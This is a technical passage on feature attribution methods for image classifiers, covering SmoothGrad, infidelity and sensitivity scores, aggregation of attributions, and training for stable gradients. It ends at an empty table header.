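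Smoothing improved the predictions only a little, and they remained poor. Each attribution is rescaled by the best constant, which can be zero, so none can score worse than a vector of zeros. On CIFAR-10 the three unsmoothed methods scored between 15.99 and 16.03, which suggests that all of them were close to that ceiling and predicted almost nothing about what happens when a square patch is removed. SHAP scored much better, at 5.78.

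The large gain in the first row has a different weakness. For that row the perturbation replaces the whole digit with a black image plus some noise. Let $D$ be the resulting drop in output, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that $D$ hardly depends on the noise. If the constant is fitted separately for each image, the infidelity becomes

$$D^2\,\frac{s^2\|\phi\|^2}{(x^\top\phi)^2+s^2\|\phi\|^2}.$$

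This is smallest when $\phi$ is proportional to $x$, which makes the heatmap a copy of the digit. Such a map can be made without access to the model. In a real network $D$ does vary with the noise, so the formula is incomplete, but it implies that an attribution can score better on this test just by looking more like the image. Consistent with this, Yeh and colleagues report that their optimal maps for this perturbation clearly show the digits. The square patches are a more demanding test, on which smoothing achieved at most a quarter of the possible improvement.

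The optimal attributions also show that infidelity and robustness are only loosely connected. On MNIST, the optimal attribution for square patches had both the lowest infidelity and the lowest max-sensitivity (0.24) in the comparison. On ImageNet, it had by far the lowest infidelity but also the highest max-sensitivity. At 1.33, its max-sensitivity was above the raw gradient's 1.16 and more than twice the smoothed gradient's.

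All the results so far come from a single width of noise. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues increased the radius of the noise from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, which takes σ from about 0.06 to 1.15. The sensitivity fell throughout, while the infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. This pattern matches the calculation for Gaussian perturbations, even though neither the noise nor the perturbations here were Gaussian. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as usual for MNIST, the widest noise was larger than the whole range of brightness, so it is no surprise that the maps became unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues reasonably conclude that one needs the right amount of smoothing, but finding it requires measuring the infidelity at several widths.

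(One inconsistency remains in their numbers. A second table gives the max-sensitivity of gradient times input on MNIST as 2.32 before smoothing and 1.82 after, compared with 0.56 and 0.28 in the main table, although the infidelities nearly agree. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the second pair can't have gone through the rescaling that the paper describes. Smoothing lowers the sensitivity in both versions, but by half in one and by about a fifth in the other.)

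### Distance from the unsmoothed map

Ye and Farnia reach the opposite conclusion about faithfulness because they measure it by the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. They trained pairs of networks on disjoint halves of a training set, using ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and computed maps for the same test images. As σ grew, the two networks' maps consistently moved closer to each other and farther from their own unsmoothed versions. They found the same trade-off with ten networks trained on ten separate parts of ImageNet and σ up to 0.3 of the pixel range.

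The distance from the unsmoothed map could only rise, and the distance between the two networks' maps could fall just because the scores shrank. For example, multiplying every raw gradient by a constant $a$ between 0 and 1 reduces the distance between the two networks' maps to $a$ times its old value and raises the distance from the raw gradient to $(1-a)\|\nabla f\|$. The two curves then look like a trade-off, although a viewer would see no change in the heatmaps.

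Ye and Farnia also report measures that such a rescaling doesn't affect. For 512 ImageNet images, they compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each pair of maps, smoothing with a σ of 0.15 and 100 copies. For gradients of the two ResNet-50s, smoothing raised the overlap (pixels in both sets divided by pixels in either) from 0.061 to 0.122. The two maps shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after, compared with 5 expected by chance. So smoothing does make the maps of separately trained networks agree more, but most of their top pixels still differ.

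The overlap rose in all 16 comparisons, which included Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, different training recipes and different architectures, but SSIM rose in only 13. For Grad-CAM on the two halves, SSIM fell from 0.872 to 0.846 because smoothing sometimes changed one map a lot and the other hardly at all. For Integrated Gradients on two recent architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, SSIM fell from 0.268 to 0.242 while the overlap more than doubled, from 0.053 to 0.121. Ye and Farnia add that the stabilising effect is highest for a proper choice of σ, which suggests that the maps stop becoming more alike beyond some width, even though the raw distances kept falling.

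Tan and Tian tested a wider range of cases, with six attribution methods and four backbones (the network architectures underneath a classifier). They report that their results support the trade-off they claim. Where their faithfulness score reduces to gradient matching, smoothing can only lower the plain gradient's score. But smoothing could raise the other methods' scores by moving attributions that start some way from the gradient closer to it, so the results for those methods are more informative.

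### When the maps of different models become alike

Ye and Farnia count growing agreement between networks as a benefit, at least for someone who wants to learn about the world from a model. Bansal and colleagues observed something similar but worried that it would make users think two different models work alike. They compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet with the raw gradients of the noise-resistant ResNet. Smoothing the ordinary network's gradients over 800 noisy copies of the input made the two networks' maps up to 1.4 times as similar, measured by SSIM. Guided Backpropagation also raised the similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377.

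Whether this worry is justified depends on the method. An exact SmoothGrad map is also a regression slope, so a user can correctly conclude that two models with the same map respond in the same way on average to noise of that width. The models may still respond very differently to a tiny change, and the smoothed maps would not show this. The regression argument doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradient by a rule that doesn't correspond to any change of the input. Some of the rise with $n$ must again be due to sampling error, because a map with less random error resembles any related map more closely.

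In a harsher test, Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 with random weights, which destroys what the network has learned about classes, and computed the rank correlation between the attribution maps before and after. A faithful attribution should change a lot. Smoothing lowered the correlation for the gradient from 0.17 to 0.10. With the signs of the scores removed, as in many published heatmaps, smoothing raised it from 0.57 to 0.62. Removing the signs changed the correlation far more than smoothing did.

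### Attacks on smoothed maps

Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity from 50 random points around each image. An attacker would search for the worst point, and random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are unlikely to come near it. The estimates therefore measure how stable a map is under random noise, and don't establish that smoothing protects it against manipulation.

Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, examined that protection directly. They evaluated methods that smooth the attribution as well as methods that smooth the model's decision surface, and found that both are robust mainly against additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel. A combination of additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the explanations. (A slight warp of the image is a typical non-additive change.)

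This limitation makes sense because SmoothGrad averages over additive noise, and the bounds on its sensitivity use the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. A barely visible warp may greatly change the pixels along every sharp edge. The original and warped images are then far apart by this measure, so the bounds allow a large change in the attribution map.

Ajalloeian and colleagues present settings in which smoothed explanations are of higher quality than the plain gradient and settings in which they are of lower quality. The comparison covers several properties, so one would expect a mixed result if the outcome depends on the choice of score. The mixed result also counts against any general rule that smoothing helps or harms.

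### Settings that average scores conceal

Like SmoothGrad, some other methods have settings that users choose by habit. Bansal and colleagues varied the settings of LIME, sliding-patch occlusion, and Meaningful-Perturbation, which searches for the smallest part of an image that one must blur to remove the prediction. LIME's map often changed when they reran it with only a different random seed, and Meaningful-Perturbation's map often changed when it started from a random mask.

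Some settings only affect how precisely a method estimates its target, such as the seed and the number of copies, while others change the target, such as the smoothing width and the size of an occlusion patch. Bansal and colleagues treat sensitivity to both kinds of setting as one problem. In one test, they placed a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps, because covering so little of the ball barely changed the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The blank heatmap from a small patch is correct, because no small part of the large ball is essential. Heatmaps made with different patch sizes can therefore disagree without error, unlike those made with different seeds.

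To see whether changing the settings affected accuracy, every map was scored by insertion and deletion, which are removal scores, and by how well it located the main object. The object score varied most. For the ordinary networks, when one setting changed, its standard deviation for a single image was on average about half its mean. Insertion and deletion varied less. Locating the object is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so the object score's large variation doesn't measure how much faithfulness varied.

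Published comparisons usually report an average over a whole dataset, where the effect of the seed nearly disappears. If a new seed raises the score of some images and lowers that of others independently, averaging over 1735 images divides the fluctuation by about 42. A setting that pushes all the scores in the same direction keeps its full effect. Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of image segments in LIME moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The average can therefore be stable even if the map a person sees for a single prediction changes from run to run.

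In their smoothing experiments, Yeh and colleagues report means over 50 images, and a mean can improve even if the attribution map for a particular image gets worse.

### The results sorted by faithfulness score

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want explanations to have, warns that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. A few lines later, it cites the theorem by Yeh and colleagues as proof that smoothing can increase faithfulness. Grouping the experiments by the faithfulness score they use removes most of the contradiction.

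| Score | Experiment | Effect of smoothing on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, digit replaced by noise | Yeh and colleagues, σ from 0.06 to 1.15 | Better at first, then worse |
| Infidelity, square patches removed | Yeh and colleagues, one width | Slightly better or unchanged |
| Distance from the unsmoothed map | Ye and Farnia, σ up to 0.3 of the range | Worse throughout |
| Score related to gradient matching | Tan and Tian, six methods | Worse as robustness rises |
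| Change after randomising the last layer | Yeh and colleagues, one width | Better with signs, slightly worse without |

Most experiments that found a gain from smoothing measured how well the attribution scores predict the effect of a sizeable change, such as a missing patch. Those that found a loss compared the smoothed map with the raw gradient or with its own unsmoothed version. The work of Mehrpanah and colleagues belongs in this second group, because their explanation gap is also a distance from the raw gradient. For gradients, the choice of evaluation metric is enough to explain why a little smoothing seems to help in some experiments and hurt in others.

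The choice of score doesn't explain every disagreement about smoothing. Infidelity rises again once the noise is wide enough, so two groups could use the same score and still disagree because one of them smoothed more. The score alone also doesn't explain why smoothing achieved 26 per cent of the possible improvement on MNIST but only about 5 per cent on ImageNet, when Yeh and colleagues used the same noise and the same type of perturbation for both. The networks and the patch sizes differed, and either could be responsible.

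The explanation also relies on comparing experiments that used different networks and noise as well as different scores. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity, Ye and Farnia measured the distance to the raw gradient, and neither measured both. A direct test would compute both scores on the same maps, at several values of σ and with enough noisy copies to make the sampling error negligible. If the explanation is right, the infidelity for patches should fall and the distance to the raw gradient should rise as σ grows from zero.

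## Experiments that combine several attributions

One can average gradients at noisy copies of an input, attributions from different methods for the same prediction, or attributions from one method under different settings. People do this in the hope that the errors partly cancel. For infidelity, a short calculation gives the exact amount of cancellation.

### What an average guarantees

Let $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^k$ be attributions of one prediction, and combine them into $\phi^\omega=\sum_i\omega_i\phi^i$ with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a perturbation $I$, the forecast error of $\phi^i$ is $e_i=I^\top\phi^i-(f(x)-f(x-I))$. Forecasts are linear in the scores, so the error of the combination is $e=\sum_i\omega_ie_i$. Expanding the squares gives

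$$\sum_i\omega_ie_i^2-e^2=\sum_i\omega_i(e_i-e)^2,$$

and averaging over $I$ turns this into

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^\omega,x)=\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^i,x)-\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)\big)^2\Big].$$

The last sum can't be negative, so the combination's score is never worse than the weighted average of its members' scores. It improves on that average by the amount the members' forecasts disagree. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) prove this identity for every score that is an expected squared distance between a linear function of the attribution and a target. Squared gradient distance is another such score.

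For max-sensitivity, written $S$, the triangle inequality gives a similar bound:

$$S(\phi^\omega,x)\le\sum_i\omega_i\,S(\phi^i,x).$$

Neither result guarantees that the combination does better than the best single attribution in it. For example, a perturbation of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ might set one of the two features, chosen at random, to zero. The output drops by 1 whichever feature is chosen, and an attribution's forecast of that drop is the score it gives the chosen feature.

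| Attribution | Scores at (1,1) | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1,0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,1) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.117 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.100 |
| Mean of the two Integrated Gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| Mean of all three | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.11 | 0.102 |

The two Integrated Gradients vectors have errors in different features, so their mean has half their infidelity. The mean is also more stable than either vector. Including the gradient in the mean improves it further, but the gradient alone has even lower infidelity and is even more stable.

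Scores that depend only on the order of the features have no such guarantee. Suppose that $f=x_1+x_2$ ignores a third feature, and that two methods return $(1,\,0,\,0.8)$ and $(0,\,1,\,0.8)$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. Removing the top-ranked feature lowers the output by 1 for both methods. The mean of the two attributions, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.8)$, ranks the irrelevant feature first. Removing that feature doesn't change the output, so the mean scores worse than either method on this removal test.

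### Means, squares and variances of noisy gradients

Two common variants of SmoothGrad pool the noisy gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. If $g_1,\dots,g_n$ are the gradients for one feature and $\bar g$ is their mean, then

$$\frac1n\sum_jg_j^2=\bar g^2+\frac1n\sum_j(g_j-\bar g)^2,$$

so SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. The three can rank features in opposite orders. If one feature has the gradients 3, −3, 3, −3 at four noisy copies and another has 1 each time, SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0. The mean describes the average direction of the model's response, while the squares describe its strength in either direction. The variance leaves out any steady response, so VarGrad gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero.

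Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, compared these variants using a test called remove and retrain. They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. A good attribution should give the highest scores to the pixels the network needs, so lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better attribution. They repeated the training five times for each setting on ImageNet and on the bird and food datasets Birdsnap and Food-101. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

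With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network had an accuracy of 0.5 per cent and a retrained one reached 63.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent on intact images. Most of the drop in accuracy without retraining therefore occurred because the images looked unfamiliar to the network.

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent. On intact images they reached 66.7 on Birdsnap and 84.5 on Food-101.

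| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 50% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

The tenth of the pixels that plain SmoothGrad ranked lowest contained almost everything a network needs to tell birds apart. SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient in this test, and Hooker and colleagues found the same when they averaged Integrated Gradients over noisy copies. Averaging helped Guided Backpropagation. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, it lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 47.7 per cent on Birdsnap and from 75.7 to 69.2 per cent on Food-101.

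The signs of the scores probably explain much of the failure. Pixels are ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last tenth have strongly negative scores, and the model may be very sensitive to them. The experiment also averaged gradients over only 15 noisy copies. At a sensitive pixel, the gradients are large and often change sign, so their mean is still large but its sign is partly random. Sensitive pixels then end up at both ends of the ranking, which is worse than spreading them at random.

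When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients without averaging, which gives the same ranking as dropping the signs, the base methods did slightly better than random. The large gains required squaring and then averaging. They did not determine why, but observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

That observation also raises a doubt about the test, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons just by blurring the attribution map. Squares and variances may therefore score better partly because their maps are compact. VarGrad's high score is another reason to doubt the test, because a method that assigns zero to every feature of a linear model can't be faithful in general.

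### Signs and colour channels

A colour image has three scores per pixel, for red, green and blue, but a heatmap shows only one. If the scores are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, their sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 1, and the largest absolute value is 0.5. The sum shows how the output responds when the pixel gets slightly brighter without changing colour. In this example, equal small changes in the three channels don't change the output. The sum doesn't show whether the model uses the pixel at all, because positive and negative scores can cancel.

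Dropping the signs causes a similar problem. For $f=x_1-x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the gradient $(1,-1)$ correctly predicts that setting both features to zero changes nothing, while the absolute values $(1,1)$ incorrectly predict a drop of 2. Dropping the signs improved the scores under remove and retrain because that test measures only how well an attribution identifies the pixels that carry information.

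Robustness scores depend on these choices too. Dropping the signs can't raise max-sensitivity, because the absolute values of two numbers are never further apart than the numbers themselves. Taking the largest absolute value over the channels can't raise it either. Summing the channels can raise it by a factor of up to $\sqrt3\approx1.7$, while averaging them reduces it to at most 0.58 of its original value. A comparison of two methods is therefore fair only if both treat signs and combine colour channels in the same way and their maps have the same overall scale.

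If two methods assign a feature large attributions with opposite signs, averaging them can give a value near zero and make the feature look unimportant.

### Averages over different methods

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) ask for explanations with low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity. They consider combining several methods by a weighted average, or by the feature-by-feature mean or median. The mean minimizes the total squared distance to the individual attributions, and the median minimizes the total absolute distance.

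Two of their conclusions go beyond what they prove. They show that the average sensitivity of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its members' sensitivities, but conclude that the mixture is no more sensitive than its least sensitive member. Mixing the gradient of $x_1x_2$ equally with a constant attribution is a counterexample, since the mixture changes half as fast as the gradient while the constant doesn't change at all. They also argue that the least sensitive mixture of two methods puts all the weight on one of them, but they minimise an upper bound on the sensitivity instead of the sensitivity itself. The even mix of the two Integrated Gradients vectors is a counterexample, since it is less sensitive than either vector.

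Averaging tends to make explanations more complex. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by entropy, which is zero if one feature has all the weight and highest if all features have equal weight. The attributions $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have a complexity of zero, but their mean $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ has the maximum for two features. To avoid this, they propose two search procedures. One moves step by step between the individual attributions and their mean, and accepts a step only if it lowers the complexity. The other finds the simplest point on the line between each pair of attributions, then repeats this with the resulting points. Neither procedure checks faithfulness during the search.

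For robustness, they suggest a method closer to smoothing that combines the Shapley values of an input with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. Unlike the noisy copies in SmoothGrad, these neighbours are real cases. They compare the method to how people reason from similar past events in medicine.

Rieger and Hansen proposed two simple rules for combining methods, which Decker and colleagues describe and use as baselines. One is the plain mean. The other divides each feature's mean score by $s+\epsilon$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that feature's scores across the methods and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This lowers the scores of features whose scores vary between methods, but it can also promote features that every method scores low. Suppose two methods score one feature 0.9 and 0.7, and both score another 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the combined scores are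 7.3 and 10, so the less important feature ranks higher.

### Weights chosen for each prediction

Decker and colleagues compute the best weights instead of fixing them in advance. For infidelity, collect the forecast errors in a row $\Gamma=(e_1,\dots,e_k)$. The problem is then

$$\min_\omega\;\omega^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma^\top\Gamma\big]\,\omega\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\omega_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_i\omega_i=1.$$

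This is a quadratic problem with one unknown per method, so standard software solves it easily even if the image has a million pixels. Giving all the weight to one method is always allowed, so the best combination can't have a higher infidelity than the best single method. For the three attributions of $x_1x_2$ in the table, the solution puts all the weight on the gradient.

Robustness fits this scheme with a small correction. The target is the attribution at a neighbouring input. For a mixture, this attribution depends on the weights, but Decker and colleagues write it as one fixed vector for all methods. If column $i$ of $\Gamma$ is instead the change $\phi^i(x)-\phi^i(x+\varepsilon)$ of method $i$, the problem stays quadratic and gives the average squared change of the mixture. The gain from mixing then comes from methods whose attributions change in different directions rather than from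 methods whose maps look different.

In practice one has to estimate the expectation from samples. Their second theorem bounds how far the estimated weights fall short of the best ones, and the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ samples. They used 50 samples to choose the weights and 200 new ones to score the result, on 500 ImageNet images per network. The two networks below appear in both the robustness and faithfulness experiments. Each experiment combined a different set of seven methods, so the best single method differs between the columns. Lower scores are better throughout.

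| Combination | ResNet18, max-sensitivity | ResNet18, infidelity | MobileNetV2, max-sensitivity | MobileNetV2, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.611 | 2.916 | 0.992 | 0.478 |
| Plain mean | 0.644 | 2.928 | 0.724 | 0.479 |
| Mean divided by disagreement | 0.618 | 2.945 | 0.686 | 0.481 |
| Weights for robustness | 0.513 | 2.956 | 0.654 | 0.483 |
| Weights for infidelity | 0.578 | 2.595 | 1.036 | 0.443 |
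| Weights for both | 0.538 | 2.729 | 0.701 | 0.467 |

The plain mean lost narrowly to the best individual method in three of the four columns, as the convexity argument allows. Weights chosen for the sum of the two objectives beat every individual method on both measures, on all the networks in the two experiments. It is therefore possible to improve on existing methods in faithfulness and robustness at once. The optimised combinations still involve a trade-off, because weights chosen for one objective do best on its measure but worse on the other. On MobileNetV2, the weights for infidelity produced maps less robust than those from SmoothGrad alone.

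Some of the gain may come from choosing a good method for each image rather than from mixing methods. The weights are specific to each image, and for most methods they ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, whereas each single method in the comparison was used for all 500 images. Picking the best single method for each image would also beat any fixed one, and a comparison with that rule would show how much the mixing adds.

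The changing weights also matter for robustness. The objective holds them fixed while the input changes, but a user who asks for an explanation of the neighbouring image gets newly computed weights. If these differ from the original ones, the map changes by more than the objective accounts for.

The result also depends on which methods are combined. If one of them produced a constant attribution, optimising for robustness alone would give that method all the weight. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that the combination would inherit any weakness shared by all the methods, and they recommend using a diverse set.

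They also checked whether the gains carry over to other scores. The weights optimised for infidelity, a measure of faithfulness, came from perturbations that blur parts of the image. When pixels were replaced with zeros instead, the combination's infidelity on ResNet18 was 2.82, compared with 3.14 for the best single method. On ROAD, a removal score where lower is better, the weights optimised for robustness scored −7.17 after removal of the top 30 per cent of pixels, compared with −6.79 for VarGrad alone and −6.12 for the weights optimised for infidelity. This mostly shows that infidelity and removal scores measure different things.

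The same approach can be used to choose a method's settings. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, using two ways of dividing the image into segments and three levels of a penalty that forces scores to zero. The optimised weights on the strong-penalty versions were significantly higher for images with a small object than for images with a large one, so a single fixed penalty would have been wrong for one of the two groups.

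### Medians and tests of significance

A few extreme values strongly affect the mean of attribution scores computed on noisy copies of an input. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) therefore use the median in *Is your explanation stable?* and report its uncertainty. Their method, MeTFA, works for any continuous distribution of scores, because an independent draw lands above the median with probability one half.

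Suppose a pixel scores above 0.5 in 9 of 10 noisy copies of an image. If its true median score were 0.5 or less, the probability of 9 or more such scores would be at most $11/1024$, or 1.1 per cent, so the pixel counts as significantly important. By the same reasoning, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest of the 10 scores is a 97.9 per cent confidence interval for the median. MeTFA averages the scores inside this interval to produce its smoothed map, so a single extreme score has no effect.

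This error rate is per pixel. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image had a median of exactly 0.5, the rule of 9 out of 10 would mark about 540 of them as significantly important.

Gan and colleagues measure stability by the standard deviation of the feature scores, and report that MeTFA is more stable than SmoothGrad. They also prove that the variance of MeTFA's map shrinks at least as fast as SmoothGrad's as the number of copies grows, but this does not show that the variance is smaller. For normally distributed scores, the variance of the median is about 1.6 times that of the mean, so the median helps mainly when extreme scores are common.

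Stability in this sense is also different from robustness, because a median can remove outliers and still jump at a kink in the function. For the ReLU unit $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, more than half of the noisy gradients are 1 whenever $x$ is positive, and more than half are 0 whenever $x$ is negative. The exact median therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, no matter how wide the noise is. The raw gradient has the same jump, but SmoothGrad does not.

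On images, they applied MeTFA to the gradient, LIME, two other methods based on sampling or optimisation, and ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Insertion and deletion scores changed slightly when measured on the original image, but improved significantly when measured on noisy versions of it. This resembles the result for infidelity, where SmoothGrad does best when the score uses the same noise as SmoothGrad.

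Gan and colleagues also report that MeTFA helps against attacks on explanations, including attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In their main illustration, an attack alters a picture of an abacus so that the heatmap is unrelated to the abacus, while the smoothed heatmap of the same altered picture looks plausible. Showing that the smoothed heatmap is also faithful to the network would require a faithfulness score on the altered picture.

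### Optimising the attribution itself

Any weighted average stays within the range of its members. Tadesse and colleagues drop this restriction and treat the scores themselves as the unknowns. Given inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, they look for the vectors $w_1,\dots,w_N$ that minimise

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,m}S_{nm}\|w_n-w_m\|^2,$$

where $S_{nm}$ says how similar two inputs are. The user sets $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ to choose the balance between gradient distance and robustness. A third term can penalise different scores for similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, and another can penalise complexity.

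Without the extra terms, the problem has an exact solution for each feature separately. Let $g$ be the column of gradients for that feature at the $N$ inputs, and let $L$ be the matrix with the row sums of $S$ on its diagonal, minus $S$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\frac{2\lambda_R}{\lambda_F}L\Big)^{-1}g.$$

For two inputs with gradients 2 and 1, a similarity of 1 and $\lambda_R=\lambda_F/4$, the scores are 1.75 and 1.25. Each score is three quarters of its own input's gradient plus one quarter of the other's. As long as the similarities aren't negative, every solution is a weighted average of gradients, so the method aggregates gradients over inputs with weights chosen for the stated goal.

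The formula covers only inputs known in advance. To explain new ones, Tadesse and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. They treat the explanation as an unknown function drawn from this distribution and the gradients as noisy measurements of it. The most probable function, for one feature, is

$$E(x)=\hat\mu+K_x\Big(K+\frac1N\mathrm{Id}\Big)^{-1}(g-\hat\mu\mathbf 1),$$

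where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, $K$ contains the assumed covariances among the $N$ known inputs, $K_x$ those between $x$ and the known inputs, and $\hat\mu$ is the estimated overall mean. The covariances are proportional to $\lambda_F/\lambda_R$, so more weight on robustness pulls the explanation towards a constant. They prove that this function approaches the minimiser of the continuous version of their objective as $N$ grows, provided that the similarity is the negative inverse of the covariance function.

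Under that condition, the Gaussian covariance they use in their image experiments can make some similarities negative. For three inputs on a line, spaced one length scale apart, the similarity is about 1.5 for neighbours but −0.7 for the two outer inputs. The objective then rewards the outer inputs for having different explanations. The solution is still a sensible smooth function, but the objective is no longer simply a penalty on differences.

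Tadesse and colleagues compared their direct optimisation method with SmoothGrad, LIME, the optimised weights of Decker and colleagues, and a genetic algorithm by Wang and colleagues (2024), which evolves a population of explanations towards many different trade-offs. Only direct optimisation covered the whole range of best trade-offs on most of their simple test functions. The optimised weights could achieve only what their six base attributions allowed, which was a serious limit on the cubic, where SmoothGrad doesn't improve robustness at all. The genetic algorithm found good explanations in some parts of the range but left gaps in others, and users can't choose which balance it aims for.

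Direct optimisation was bound to do well here, because the comparison used the two losses it minimises. The experiment also tested a weaker version of the method, with one set of weights for all inputs, whereas Decker and colleagues choose new weights for every prediction. The experiment still shows that the familiar methods fall short of the best possible balance under these two losses, sometimes by a lot.

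On the small problems, direct optimisation took almost no time per setting, compared with 33 seconds for the optimised weights and 41 for the genetic algorithm. With a ResNet-50, Tadesse and colleagues explained 1000 ImageNet photographs using the gradients at up to 1000 other photographs. The total loss approached that of the exact solution as they used more of these other photographs. They name scale as a limitation, particularly when the chosen properties require a quadratic program. If a term ties neighbouring pixels together, the problem can no longer be solved separately for each feature, and 1000 greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels give a single problem with about 50 million unknowns.

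## Experiments that retrain the model for more stable attributions

A network can be trained so that its gradient changes slowly with the input, whereas smoothing, averaging and direct optimisation change only the explanation. The plain gradient of such a network is stable without averaging, and its gradient distance is zero, as it is for any network's plain gradient. Any drawback therefore has to appear in another measure, usually accuracy.

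### How training can steady a gradient

The best-known technique is adversarial training, which people normally use to protect predictions. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* shows how this relates to curvature. For changes of length at most $r$, a second-order expansion limits the increase of the loss $\ell$ to roughly

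$$r\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12r^2\max_i|\xi_i|,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$. When $r$ is small the first term dominates, so adversarial training mainly shortens the gradient and only secondarily reduces curvature. A shorter gradient need not give a steadier heatmap, because rescaling all the scores leaves the heatmap unchanged.

A more direct method adds a penalty on curvature to the loss. Another replaces the ReLU units with softplus units, $\tfrac1\rho\log(1+e^{\rho z})$, whose second derivative never exceeds $\rho/4$, so a small $\rho$ gives a gently curved network. Training with softplus units from the start produces a different model, but the replacement can also be made after training. For networks with one hidden layer, the gradient of the softplus version then approximates SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, so replacing the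 units after training is another way to smooth the explanation.

Ranking-based penalties have a narrower aim. They let the scores change as long as the same features stay at the top.

### Penalising curvature

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proposes smooth surface regularisation, which adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix to the training objective. In a ReLU network the class scores have no second derivatives to penalise, but the loss does, because it converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which is curved. If the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores $z_c$ and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, the matrix is

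$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,\qquad v^\top\tilde Hv=\mathrm{Var}_{c\sim p}\big(v^\top\nabla z_c\big).$$

The second equation means that the penalty is the variance of the class scores' slopes in the direction where they vary most. It takes little computation because the nonzero eigenvalues of $\tilde H$ are also those of a matrix with one row per class. For CIFAR-10, that matrix is 10 by 10, while $\tilde H$ is 3072 by 3072.

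However, the kinks where a ReLU network's gradient jumps contribute nothing to this penalty. A network can lower the penalty by shrinking its gradients or by becoming more confident. With two classes, the penalty is $p(1-p)$ times a squared slope, so raising the probability of the predicted class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it by a factor of about nine without moving any kinks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty makes heatmaps more stable.

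The paper trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the attributions of 500 images, allowing changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels per pixel. The table gives the cosine distance between the maps before and after the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. Each number is the area under a curve that spans three doublings of the limit, so dividing it by three gives the average distance. IG-NORM is an earlier method that needs more computation. During training, it searches near each input for the largest change in Integrated Gradients and penalises that change.

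| Training | Training accuracy | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
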